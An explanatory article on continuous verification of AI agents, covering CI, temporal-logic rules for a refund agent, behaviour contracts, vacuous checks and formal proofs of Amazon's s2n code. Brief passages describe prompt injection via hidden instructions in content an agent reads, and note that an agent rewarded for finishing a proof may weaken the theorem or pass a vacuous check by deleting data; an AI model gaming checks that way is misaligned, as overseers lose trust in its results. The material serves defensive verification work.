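# Continuous Verification for AI Agent Systems: Checking What an Agent Does Before and After Deployment

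## What does continuous verification of an AI agent mean?

Continuous verification means confirming that a software system still has its stated properties after every relevant change, and checking those properties while the system is in use. It extends continuous integration, in which programmers merge their changes often and a server tests each one automatically. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or paying a refund, and ordinary code carries them out. Continuous integration carries over only partly from ordinary programs to agents, because an agent's behavior can change even when nobody on the team has touched its code.

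### One change, from proposal to release

In continuous integration (CI), each member of a team merges work into a shared codebase at least once a day, and an automated build with tests checks every merge. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) follows one such change at a fictional magic-potion company, where a programmer adds support for flying potions to the quality software. The programmer copies the current shared version, confirms that its tests pass, and writes the new code together with new tests. An hour or so later, the programmer pulls in the changes colleagues have merged and runs everything again, and a test fails. A colleague had moved some logic out of a function and into all the places that called it, but could not have seen the new potion code, which also calls that function. Each change worked on its own, so the fault appeared only when the combined program ran.

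After the repair, the programmer sends the change to the shared repository, where a CI server builds and tests it again in a reference environment. Some teams keep the change on a side branch until that build succeeds, which makes the build a gate, meaning a check whose failure stops a merge or a release. The first round of tests should take about ten minutes, so it uses stand-ins for slow parts such as the database. A second round with the real database might take a couple of hours. Scripts then install the new version, sometimes for a small group of users first, and can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

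Most software also relies on libraries from other organisations. Fowler advises fetching new versions about daily and testing them as if they came from a teammate. He also advises naming a particular version in every build, never "the latest", so that anyone can rebuild last year's product exactly. Teams that build on a hosted language model often cannot rebuild an old product exactly.

### Properties, specifications, traces

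Fowler concedes that tests do not prove that a program has no bugs. They run it only on inputs that somebody picked. Monteiro, Gadelha and Cordeiro (2019) illustrate this limit with a small library for growable arrays in *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry*. One existing test inserts the number 123 at position 10 and confirms that position 10 now holds 123. The programmer wants to know whether insertion works this way for every valid position and every value.

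That wider statement is a semantic property, a statement about what a program does when it runs. "No line is longer than 80 characters" is not a semantic property, because it concerns only the program's text. A semantic property written precisely enough for a machine to check is a specification. Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. In the array example, one assumption is that the array starts in a valid state.

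With an agent, the interesting properties usually concern a sequence of actions, for instance that it never pays a refund before a manager has approved it. The evidence for or against such a property lies in the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and the results it received. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of research on validating agents, write a somewhat fuller record as a sequence of triples,

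τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T)),

where s is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, a is the action, and m holds notes such as the time and the tool's identifier. The state may be only partly visible.

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a property holds, is violated or is still undecided. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a monitor of about a dozen lines that observes each event, appends it to the trace, evaluates every property and, on a violation, pauses the agent, rolls back or calls a human. Detecting a bad refund after the money has gone is of limited use, so enforcement and repair also matter. Enforcement holds back or changes an action so that a violation does not take effect, and repair restores an acceptable state after a violation and removes its cause.

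### The limit that Rice proved

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property (Rice's theorem). A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

Refunds can illustrate the argument. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether there is any request on which the program approves a refund above $100. For any program A and input i, we can build a program T that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then approves whatever refund the request asks for. T approves refunds above $100 exactly when A finishes on i, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can solve.

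The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, and programmers produce them routinely. It does mean that every practical method gives something up:

- Bound the inputs. The tool checks every run up to some input size or number of loop passes, and leaves longer runs unchecked.
- Over-approximate. The analysis considers more behaviours than the program really has. If even this larger set contains no violation, the program has none, but some alarms will be false.
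- Supply proof hints. Somebody writes down intermediate facts, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop, and the tool checks the proof built on them. A correct program without good hints may fail the check.
- Sample runs. This is testing, and its evidence covers the runs in the sample.
- Check only the run in progress. A monitor makes no claim about other runs.

The language model inside an agent is hard to verify because it is large and most of what people ask of it has no precise specification. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because producing one word is a finite computation. The code around the model is ordinary code, and all five methods apply to it.

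### Where the idea came from

Formal verification is hard to combine with daily merging if every change requires proving everything again. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) observed that companies had rarely made formal reasoning part of developing large codebases. O'Hearn proposed reasoning about a codebase in the same iterative way that programmers change it, and reported experience of doing so at Facebook. A 2010 paper on embedded software had already used "continuous verification" in its title, and in 2018 Chudnov and colleagues described the continuous formal verification of s2n, Amazon's implementation of a protocol for encrypting internet traffic.

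A year later Monteiro and colleagues proposed a general recipe for projects written in C. It starts from the functions that a change touches:

1. A quick comparison of the structure of the old and new code filters out harmless edits, such as a new comment or a consistent renaming.
2. If the structure differs, a slower formal check tries to prove that the old and new versions return the same results for the same inputs. Success also spares any unchanged function that depends on this one. The question is undecidable in general, so the check has a time limit, and when time runs out the recipe treats the versions as different.
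3. For functions that do differ, the recipe takes the existing tests and replaces their concrete numbers with "any value". A model checker, a program that searches exhaustively through the states a program can reach, then looks for a violation.

The goal was to get an answer in, for example, under five minutes. One acknowledged weakness was that letting inputs take any value can send the search down paths that the real program never follows. In 2019 the tool was still being built, and the plan was illustrated with a worked example using a library with 22 tests.

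Later work extends the idea to a system's whole life. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later evolution. It produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Their software rebuilds the argument whenever a specification or verification result changes. So far they have developed the design phase, which they demonstrate on a robot that inspects nuclear sites.

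### The parts of an agent system

An agent system consists of a language model, its prompt, tools, memory, permission rules and the code that runs them. At each step, the code typically builds the model's input from standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier sessions, retrieved documents and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments. The code checks the call against the permission rules, executes it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the task is done or the system reaches a limit. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a separate server provide tools and their descriptions.

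The team that owns an agent may control little of this. Song (2026) claims in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that most changes to an agent's parts start outside the owning team. Song gives no count to support this, but several other studies show how it happens.

Model providers are the obvious source of changes in a deployed agent's behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no version change visible to customers. Because the measure counts only code that runs exactly as returned, the drop does not show that the model became that much worse at programming. But a program that executes the output unread would still fail more often.

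*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, and five document a name that customers can pin to one fixed version. Only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has pointed to several successive models since May 2024. One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author audited the evidence. The results therefore describe what providers disclose and don't show how often they change models without announcing it.

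An agent's behaviour can change even if its model is pinned, because the product around the model can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three edits that left the model unchanged. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. The third added a line to the prompt limiting the length of replies, which caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the prompt line. When Anthropic released these edits, customers who had built workflows on the agent saw its behaviour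 change without having changed anything themselves.

Tools drift in the same way, and a change can reverse the effect of an identical call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. When a call to create a code repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. If an agent writes its call for the newer version but the server still runs the older one, the agent publishes code it was supposed to keep private. In this case the tool's description changed along with the default, but the study also found that releases with matching descriptions can give the same call different security effects, which comparing descriptions will not catch.

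*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such change is by following 515 MCP servers through 9,273 past versions. By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools present at the start had been modified and another 22.1% deprecated. The study then gave twelve models 201 tasks on original and altered servers. On the altered servers, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Many real old versions no longer ran, so the alterations came from a language model imitating real developers. This makes the size of the drop less certain than the rate of change. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

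Changes in retrieved data or memory can make an agent fail even when none of its components has been updated. A search index goes stale, a permission expires, or a note the agent saved in March is out of date by June. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves and had begun to use for sensitive work. When somebody asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, and who would be told, nobody could answer. Levy and Berger propose scheduled checks of whether documents are reachable, tools respond and sample questions still get acceptable answers. They call this continuous assurance, and they do not claim that it proves the agent's answers correct.

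For an agent, "every relevant change" has to cover much more than commits. Song proposes a release manifest, a file that records the exact version of every prompt, model, tool description and policy used together. Under this proposal, a model replacement forced by the provider counts as a new release. This works to the extent that suppliers reveal what they are running. The section on software assurance covers what a team should recheck after each kind of change.

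### How far research has followed

Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers, published between January 2019 and March 2026, on testing, monitoring or otherwise validating agents and related autonomous systems. They describe five ways in which classical testing does not fit agents.

| Mismatch | Classical testing assumes | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | The same start can lead to different sequences of actions |
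| Decomposition | Sound parts, plus tests of how they fit, support claims about the whole | Failures often arise between model, memory, tools and people |
| Specification | Requirements are explicit statements about inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context |
| Environment | A fixed test set-up can stand in for the world | Services, data and human responses keep changing |
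| Temporal | Correctness is settled before release | Behaviour drifts with memory, updates and new workflows |

Some of these problems are not new, as the paper acknowledges. Engineers of robots and vehicles have long dealt with changing surroundings, and testers of concurrent software have long dealt with results that vary from run to run. The paper identifies three problems that are specific to agents, or at least worse in them: an open-ended range of actions, natural-language interfaces whose meaning can change without warning, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history.

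Continuous verification exists to address the question in the temporal row, which has attracted the least work. Only 14 of the 262 papers mainly study whether evidence about a system stays valid over time, while 105 mainly study how well agents behave. A second reader who labelled the same papers independently counted 10 temporal papers. The temporal share has also fallen, from 7 of the 53 papers published before 2025 to 7 of the 209 published since, as evaluations of language-model agents multiplied.

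These figures measure how much researchers published. The study did not assess quality, so a low count is not evidence that the existing methods are weak. The study also counts each paper under only one main subject, which hides some relevant work. For example, 32 of the 61 papers filed under safety contribute some form of runtime monitor.

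## Which properties of an agent can be stated precisely?

Some properties of agents are easy to turn into specifications and others resist it. A customer-support agent for an online shop has both kinds. It can look up orders, ask a manager for approval, issue refunds, send standard confirmations and write free-form replies to customers. The shop wants three rules to hold:

- R1: The agent issues no refund above $200 without an unused approval for that same order.
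- R2: A confirmation follows every refund within ten agent steps.
- R3: The agent never tells a customer anything that contradicts the refund policy.

### Writing the rules as formulas

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a step here is one action by the agent together with its result. Take a single order. Let *large* be true at any step where the agent refunds more than $200 on it, and let *approved* be true at any step where a manager's approval for it comes back. A first attempt at R1 is

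G(large → O approved).

G p ("always") is true if p holds at this step and every later one, O p ("once") is true if p holds now or held earlier, and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore demands an approval somewhere before each large refund. It misses the word "unused", because after one approval the agent could issue large refunds on the order all day. A better version is

G(large → Y(¬large S approved)).

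Here ¬ means "not", and Y p ("previous") is true if there was a previous step and p held at it. The formula p S q ("since") is true if q held at the current step or an earlier one, and p has held at every step after that. The rule therefore requires an approval before each large refund, with no other large refund in between. The sequence approval, large refund, large refund breaks the rule at its third step.

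The English rule leaves open whether the agent may issue two large refunds after a manager approves twice in a row. The formula forbids the second refund because it treats two unused approvals as one. To allow it, a shop needs a counter that rises with each approval, falls with each large refund and never drops below zero. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps such counters outside the formula and gives the formula only the result of a comparison.

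Basic temporal logic has no variables, so it can't express "that same order" directly. In practice, a checker evaluates the formula separately for each order. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. It compares every proposed tool call with rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules use the same three past operators (previous, once and since) and can restrict them to events about one customer, conversation or record.

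R2 looks forward in time:

G(refund → F≤10 confirmed).

F p ("eventually") is true if p holds now or later. X p ("next") is true if there is a next step and p holds there. The bounded form F≤10 p is short for "p holds in at least one of the next ten steps". If the conversation ends three steps after a refund with no confirmation, R2 is false.

Forward operators can express order as well. Xiao and colleagues write "refund only after a policy check" as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. The formula p U q ("until") is true if q holds now or later and p holds at every step before then. The symbol ∨ means "or", and the second half, G ¬refund, covers conversations in which the agent never issues a refund.

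R3 has the shortest formula, G ¬contradicts, but someone still has to decide when *contradicts* is true. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days, and two conversations have identical tool calls, but the agent writes "you have 30 days to return this" in the first and "you have 90 days" in the second. Only the first satisfies R3. Any formula over the tool calls has the same truth value for both conversations, so no such formula can express R3.

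A formula can also test the text of a reply. Xiao and colleagues, for example, include a test for whether the model's output matches a pattern. A pattern for "90 days" catches the bad reply above, but it misses "three months" and "don't worry about the deadline". It also flags the correct sentence "you can't return it after 90 days". Separating the bad replies from the correct one requires judging what each reply means.

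Sankar and colleagues tested attacks whose harm lay in the reply text. In customer-service and travel conversations, the guard reduced the attacks' success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

A second language model can make the judgement, though it makes mistakes too. Sankar and colleagues had a model flag conversations that broke the written policy, then audited 88 of the flags. Some were wrong because the model had overlooked facts in the system's records. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming although the records showed that the customer's line was abroad.

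The shop can at least reduce the part of R3 that needs a judge. If ordinary code fills the refund amount and the return deadline into a fixed template, the shop can check both by comparing fields. The free-form sentences around the template still need a judge. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses fixed rules to check whether the details a customer confirmed match those the agent submitted.

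### What could settle each kind of property

It helps to sort properties by what they range over, because this determines what a team has to record.

| The property ranges over | Example for the refund agent | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No single refund exceeds $500 | The call's arguments, plus any account facts the rule mentions |
| An order of actions | R1 and R2 | The full trace, with an order number on each refund, approval and confirmation |
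| The flow of information | The account that receives a refund never comes from an email the agent read | A record of where each value came from |
| A final outcome | The customer's balance is right when the conversation ends | The database afterwards, compared with the expected state |
| The meaning of text | R3 | A judgement by a person or a model, with the policy at hand |

Even a rule about a single action can depend on information outside the tool call. Checking "Refund only the customer who placed the order" requires knowing who placed it, and the agent's own claim is poor evidence. Sankar and colleagues read the database just before each decision. Xiao and colleagues had no database access when they scored recorded customer-service conversations, so they kept the 37 policy rules they could check from tool names, arguments and call order, and dropped those that needed database facts.

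Information flow matters most for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Yu and colleagues examined nine attack goals in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, and found that checking whether the user had named the recipient covered seven of them. Xiao and colleagues' version of this check treats a value as suspect if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's messages. This test takes little computation but is approximate, since it loses track of information once the model has reworded it. A single trace cannot prove that "the email had no influence on the refund", because that property is defined by comparing two runs, one with the email and one without.

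Outcomes are easier to score. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the final database with the correct one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this method for removing subjective judgement. But the written policy that determines the correct answer can still be unclear. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of such benchmarks in which small ambiguities in the policy wording changed whether a run counted as a success.

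An agent can also reach the correct outcome while breaking procedural rules. Xiao and colleagues rescored runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which each model had attempted every task four times. Claude 3.7, now an old model, reached the right final state on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. In every one of those tasks, it broke at least one rule in at least one attempt. Much of the gap came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. A team that reads only the combined score for correctness and compliance can't tell whether its agent skips identity checks or only writes to customers in the same turn as a tool call.

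### Behaviour contracts

Each formula covers one rule. A behaviour contract collects what a team expects of an agent into a single versioned document. The idea comes from Bertrand Meyer's design by contract, in which programmers state what must be true before a routine runs, what must be true afterwards and what must stay true throughout. Song adapts this to agents with a contract of five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G), where G has nothing to do with the "always" operator. For the refund agent it could look like this, with invented limits in the last row:

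| Part | What it holds | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| C: context | The caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs | The customer has logged in and owns the order. The agent needs the order record, earlier refunds, approvals and the current policy |
| I: input | The request that starts the task | A message asking for money back |
| A: acceptable outcomes | A set of results, any of which will do | A refund with a confirmation, a refusal that cites the policy, a question about which order the customer means, or a handover to a person |
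| V: verdict | A procedure for grading the trace | Code evaluates the formulas for R1 and R2, and a model whose grades the team has compared with experts' grades judges R3 |
| G: operating envelope | Resource limits and absolute prohibitions | R1, at most 30 tool calls, and at most $0.50 in model costs |

The contract can include R3, which is not a formula, because it allows graded checks alongside coded ones. A run passes only if both kinds of check pass. If a grader cannot reach a conclusion, the verdict is "indeterminate", which Song counts as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, the team excludes indeterminate runs from the pass rate and reports them separately.

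The contract catches a common bug in how agents handle missing evidence. Before paying, the refund agent looks up earlier refunds on the order. If the lookup times out and the code treats this as "no earlier refunds", the shop may pay twice. Song's contracts therefore label each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty (the lookup worked and found nothing), failed or stale. An agent that lacks something it needs complies only if it names what is missing and either declines to decide or hands over to a person.

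Song shows the difference with a small program that allocates 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One centre has 400 kilowatts free and the other's record is missing. A version using a common coding shortcut read the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence. The test used no language model, and the numbers in Song's other case study are made up for illustration. The method also offers no proofs. There is little evidence so far on how much such contracts improve working agents.

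Xiao and colleagues define a contract as a pair of formulas, an assumption A about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee G about its conduct. The assumption might be that the policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. A trace satisfies the contract if A → G is true. This makes it possible to tell whether the agent or its surroundings are at fault, but when the assumption fails, the agent satisfies the contract whatever it does. Song's version specifies what the agent should do in that case. Other contracts add recovery terms. For example, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists corrective actions for lesser violations (see the section on repair).

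### Meeting the specification and missing the intent

R1 is too weak in two ways. First, an agent can refund $750 without approval by issuing five refunds of $150, none of which counts as large. A limit on the total refunded per order would prevent this. Second, R1 ties an approval to an order but not to an amount, so a manager who approves a $250 refund has also, under R1, approved one of $2,500. The approval therefore has to record the amount, much as Sankar and colleagues tie a customer's consent to one exact action with its arguments and let the agent use that consent once.

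A policy's written description sometimes disagrees with its formal rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to AWS's language for access rules, gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Another AWS page words the same policy as "less than $500", which matches the code, and warns that policies must be unambiguous.

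Such slips become more common when a language model does the translating. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from two customer-service policies, then ran simple checks on the results, such as whether each rule refers to an argument that its tool accepts. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first, but the model's rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have started. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake, though less often.

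These checks find rules that cannot work but miss workable rules that misstate the policy. A phone company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model did the opposite and wrote a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over past successful conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

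*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. It cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures cover a single language and benchmark, and the review's search ended in May 2026, so they don't give an error rate for today's models on refund policies.

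A specification can also be vacuously true. If the agent never issues a refund, R2 holds, and so does any other rule about what must follow a refund. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the usual definition, under which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the whole is true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) covers rules like R2, in which a response must follow a request within a time limit. It tests for vacuity with a second formula, which for R2 would be G ¬refund. A trace that satisfies this formula contains no refunds, so it provides no evidence about confirmations.

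Continuous verification is especially vulnerable to this, because a tool update can stop a working rule from detecting violations. Suppose the payment provider renames the tool "issue_refund" to "create_refund" and the formulas still use the old name. R1 and R2 are then true of every trace, so their checks always pass. One precaution is to include, for each rule, a test conversation that breaks it and to confirm that the check fails.

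In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that 47 checks in their own published catalogue of agent tasks were vacuous, although all 47 had passed review. One check, for a bookkeeping task, confirmed that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. Each line of the check was correct, which helps explain why reviewers missed the fault. The repaired check also requires that the original transactions still exist. Another check, for invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed any fake citation to a report that was not on the list.

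Finally, a property may hold only in a simplified model of the system. Suppose the shop's checker counts a refund when the payment service reports success, and assumes that a failed call moves no money. But the service sometimes pays and then loses the connection. The agent tries again, and the customer receives $300 twice on one approval. The trace contains only one successful refund, so R1 holds in the trace even though the actual payments violate it. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by marking the approval as used before the tool runs and leaving it marked while the result is unknown.

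### If proofs become cheap

Language models are getting good at writing formal proofs (see the section on broken proofs). In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficulty is now moving to writing the specification. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the definitions match the program or that the theorem is what anyone wanted to prove. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and audits, so they have a commercial interest in the view that specifications need experts.

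Tolmach and Klaus's examples are still persuasive. In one, a model had to formalise the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. In another, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a widely used distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

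Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist outside the company, agrees in the blog post *Prediction* that the challenge will move to specification, but is more optimistic because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand, which will no longer be necessary. For example, the seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years.

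Writing a specification can also expose bugs before anyone proves anything. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the code of the company's toolkit for building agents. By Cherny's account, a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs were real and call formalisation an excellent way to find them, since it forces people and AI models to spell out their assumptions. But they object to treating such a run as evidence that the remaining code is correct. They recommend translating the code mechanically, by fixed rules, to connect the formal model to the program. A lighter option is to run both on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some mismatches but doesn't prove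 that none remain.

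## How can formal checks run on every code change?

Tolmach and Klaus advise translating a program into its formal model by fixed rules, so that the model matches the code. Amazon has done this in continuous integration (CI) since 2016. For cryptographic code, it proves that the program computes what a mathematical specification describes. For lower-level library code, it checks every input up to a size limit for memory errors. Facebook (now Meta) uses a less demanding method that scans tens of millions of lines for likely bugs without asking programmers to write specifications. These methods work on the ordinary code around the language model, although nobody designed them for AI agents.

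### Proving that code matches a specification

Amazon's s2n library, now called s2n-tls, implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. One part of it computes HMAC, a short tag that lets a recipient detect whether anyone has altered a message. The sender and recipient share a secret key k, and the tag for a message m is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits by exclusive or, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and opad and ipad are fixed constants.

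Cryptol is a language for writing cryptographic algorithms as mathematical functions. Galois, a company that builds verification tools, worked with Amazon to prove that the C code for HMAC in s2n gives the same results as a Cryptol specification. According to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, the specification takes three lines and the C code takes 103, but the C code also has to manage memory and accept a message in pieces as they arrive.

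The proof uses Galois' Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), which relies on symbolic execution. This means running a program with symbols in place of its inputs. Take the line

if (x > 10) y = x - 10; else y = 0;

Symbolic execution keeps x as a variable and records the result as the expression "x − 10 if x > 10, otherwise 0". Suppose the specification is y = max(x, 10) − 10. SAW uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for an x for which the two expressions differ. If no such x exists, the code matches the specification for every input. If one does, the solver returns it, and the programmer can use it to debug the code.

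SAW unrolls loops, so it needs to know how many times each loop can run. The HMAC proof therefore fixes the lengths of the key and the message but covers all possible contents. Galois' *Verifying s2n HMAC with SAW* notes that a 64-byte key and a 64-byte message allow 2¹⁰²⁴ possible inputs, so a test suite would need more than 10³⁰⁸ tests to support the same claim.

The engineers ran the proof for six hash functions, with three key lengths for each and six message lengths for each key length. They needed three key lengths because the code pads short keys, hashes long ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The runs took about ten minutes on average, well within the CI service's limit of an hour. TLS messages can be 16 kilobytes long, and checking every length on every change would have taken too long, so the engineers chose lengths that together exercise every branch of the code. For the other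 lengths, the evidence is stronger than testing would give but is not a proof. The proof also assumes that the hash functions are correct, because SAW replaces each call to them with a specification.

HMAC code could match its specification and still be insecure if the algorithm were weak. Other researchers had already proved, under assumptions about the hash function, that nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits. The s2n engineers linked their Cryptol specification to this result using Coq, a tool for checking proofs that people write largely by hand. CI doesn't rerun the Coq proofs. They took slow manual work, but they cover the specification, which rarely changes. The HMAC standard had been updated only once since 2002, and that update didn't change the function's behaviour.

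The engineers also verified s2n's random-bit generator and its handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. They proved that the handshake code can produce only sequences of message types that the TLS 1.2 standard allows. The proof doesn't cover the contents of the messages, but the work still uncovered missing branches in the handshake code, which Amazon fixed. HMAC and the random-bit generator took about three months each, and the handshake took eight, partly because the engineers had to extend their tools.

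In roughly the first year, CI reran the proofs 956 times and the engineers had to update them by hand only three times. This somewhat overstates how robust the proofs are, since many of those runs followed changes to other parts of the code. But several design choices did help:

- The specifications relate a function's inputs to its outputs and do not mention the loops inside it, so a programmer can usually rewrite the body without touching the proof.
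- The proofs tolerate new data fields that don't affect the result. The record that s2n keeps for each connection has around 50 fields, and programmers often add one for something like logging.
- The lower-level Cryptol specification has the same structure as the C code, so the solver can usually match the two without human help.

A proof that never fails might be checking nothing, like the vacuous rules in the previous section. To guard against this, the engineers kept a set of deliberately broken versions of s2n, including one with the original handshake bug, and confirmed that the proof scripts rejected each one.

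The test overview of s2n-tls still lists the SAW proofs for all three components, but GitHub user lrstewart reported in 2025 that a change to the hashing code had broken the HMAC proof (*EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*). The proof depended on the exact layout of data structures in OpenSSL, another cryptographic library, and s2n had stopped using those structures. AWS (2024) applies the same approach to AWS-LC, its general cryptographic library. Every change must pass all the formal checks, which take about half an hour. Some of that library is hand-optimised assembly code. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports that solvers could not complete the proofs for this code unaided, so engineers had to guide them by rewriting the formulas.

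Verifying one component of a library doesn't show that the whole library is correct. In July 2026 AWS (2026) disclosed that s2n-tls could silently drop encrypted records under TLS 1.3 and could leak memory in some connections. Neither fault contradicts a proof about HMAC, random bits or the order of TLS 1.2 handshake messages.

### Checking every input up to a bound

Most code has no document that specifies what it should compute, as a cryptographic standard does, but nearly all code should avoid reading outside its own memory, dividing by zero or producing numbers too large for their variables. AWS checks C code for these faults with CBMC, a bounded model checker that searches all runs of a program up to a chosen number of loop passes.

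Suppose the shop from the previous section writes a permission check in C. To stop the agent from splitting one large refund into several small ones, the check adds up everything refunded on an order. To verify it, a programmer writes a proof harness, a short function that looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs open:

```c
bool may_refund(const int *past, int n, int amount) {
    int total = amount;                // all sums are in cents
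    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total = total + past[i];
    return total <= 20000;             // the $200 limit
}

void may_refund_harness(void) {
    int n, amount, past[3];            // no values: CBMC covers them all
    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= n && n <= 3);
    __CPROVER_assume(amount > 0);
    for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)
        __CPROVER_assume(0 <= past[i] && past[i] <= 20000);

    if (may_refund(past, n, amount))
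        assert(amount <= 20000);
}
```

The harness asserts that the function never permits a single refund above $200. To check this, CBMC replaces the loop in `may_refund` with copies of its body. Three copies give

t₀ = amount
t₁ = t₀ + past₀ if n > 0, otherwise t₀
t₂ = t₁ + past₁ if n > 1, otherwise t₁
t₃ = t₂ + past₂ if n > 2, otherwise t₂.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy the assumptions as well as t₃ ≤ 20,000 and amount > 20,000. No such values exist in ordinary arithmetic, but a C integer usually has 32 bits, and CBMC models it exactly. If the order has one earlier refund of one cent and the agent asks for $21,474,836.47, the total exceeds the largest 32-bit integer and typically wraps round to a large negative number, which is below the limit, so the function permits the refund. A tester who tries a few plausible amounts will not find this. The shop can fix it by refusing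 any amount above 20,000 before the loop starts, and the harness then passes.

Three copies are enough only if the loop never needs a fourth pass. CBMC can check this with an unwinding assertion, which here requires n ≤ 3 after the last copy. If a programmer changes the harness to allow ten earlier refunds but leaves the number of copies at three, the assertion fails and CBMC reports that the bound is too small. CBMC does not warn about cases that the assumption n ≤ 3 excludes, so the harness can pass while orders with more than three earlier refunds remain unchecked.

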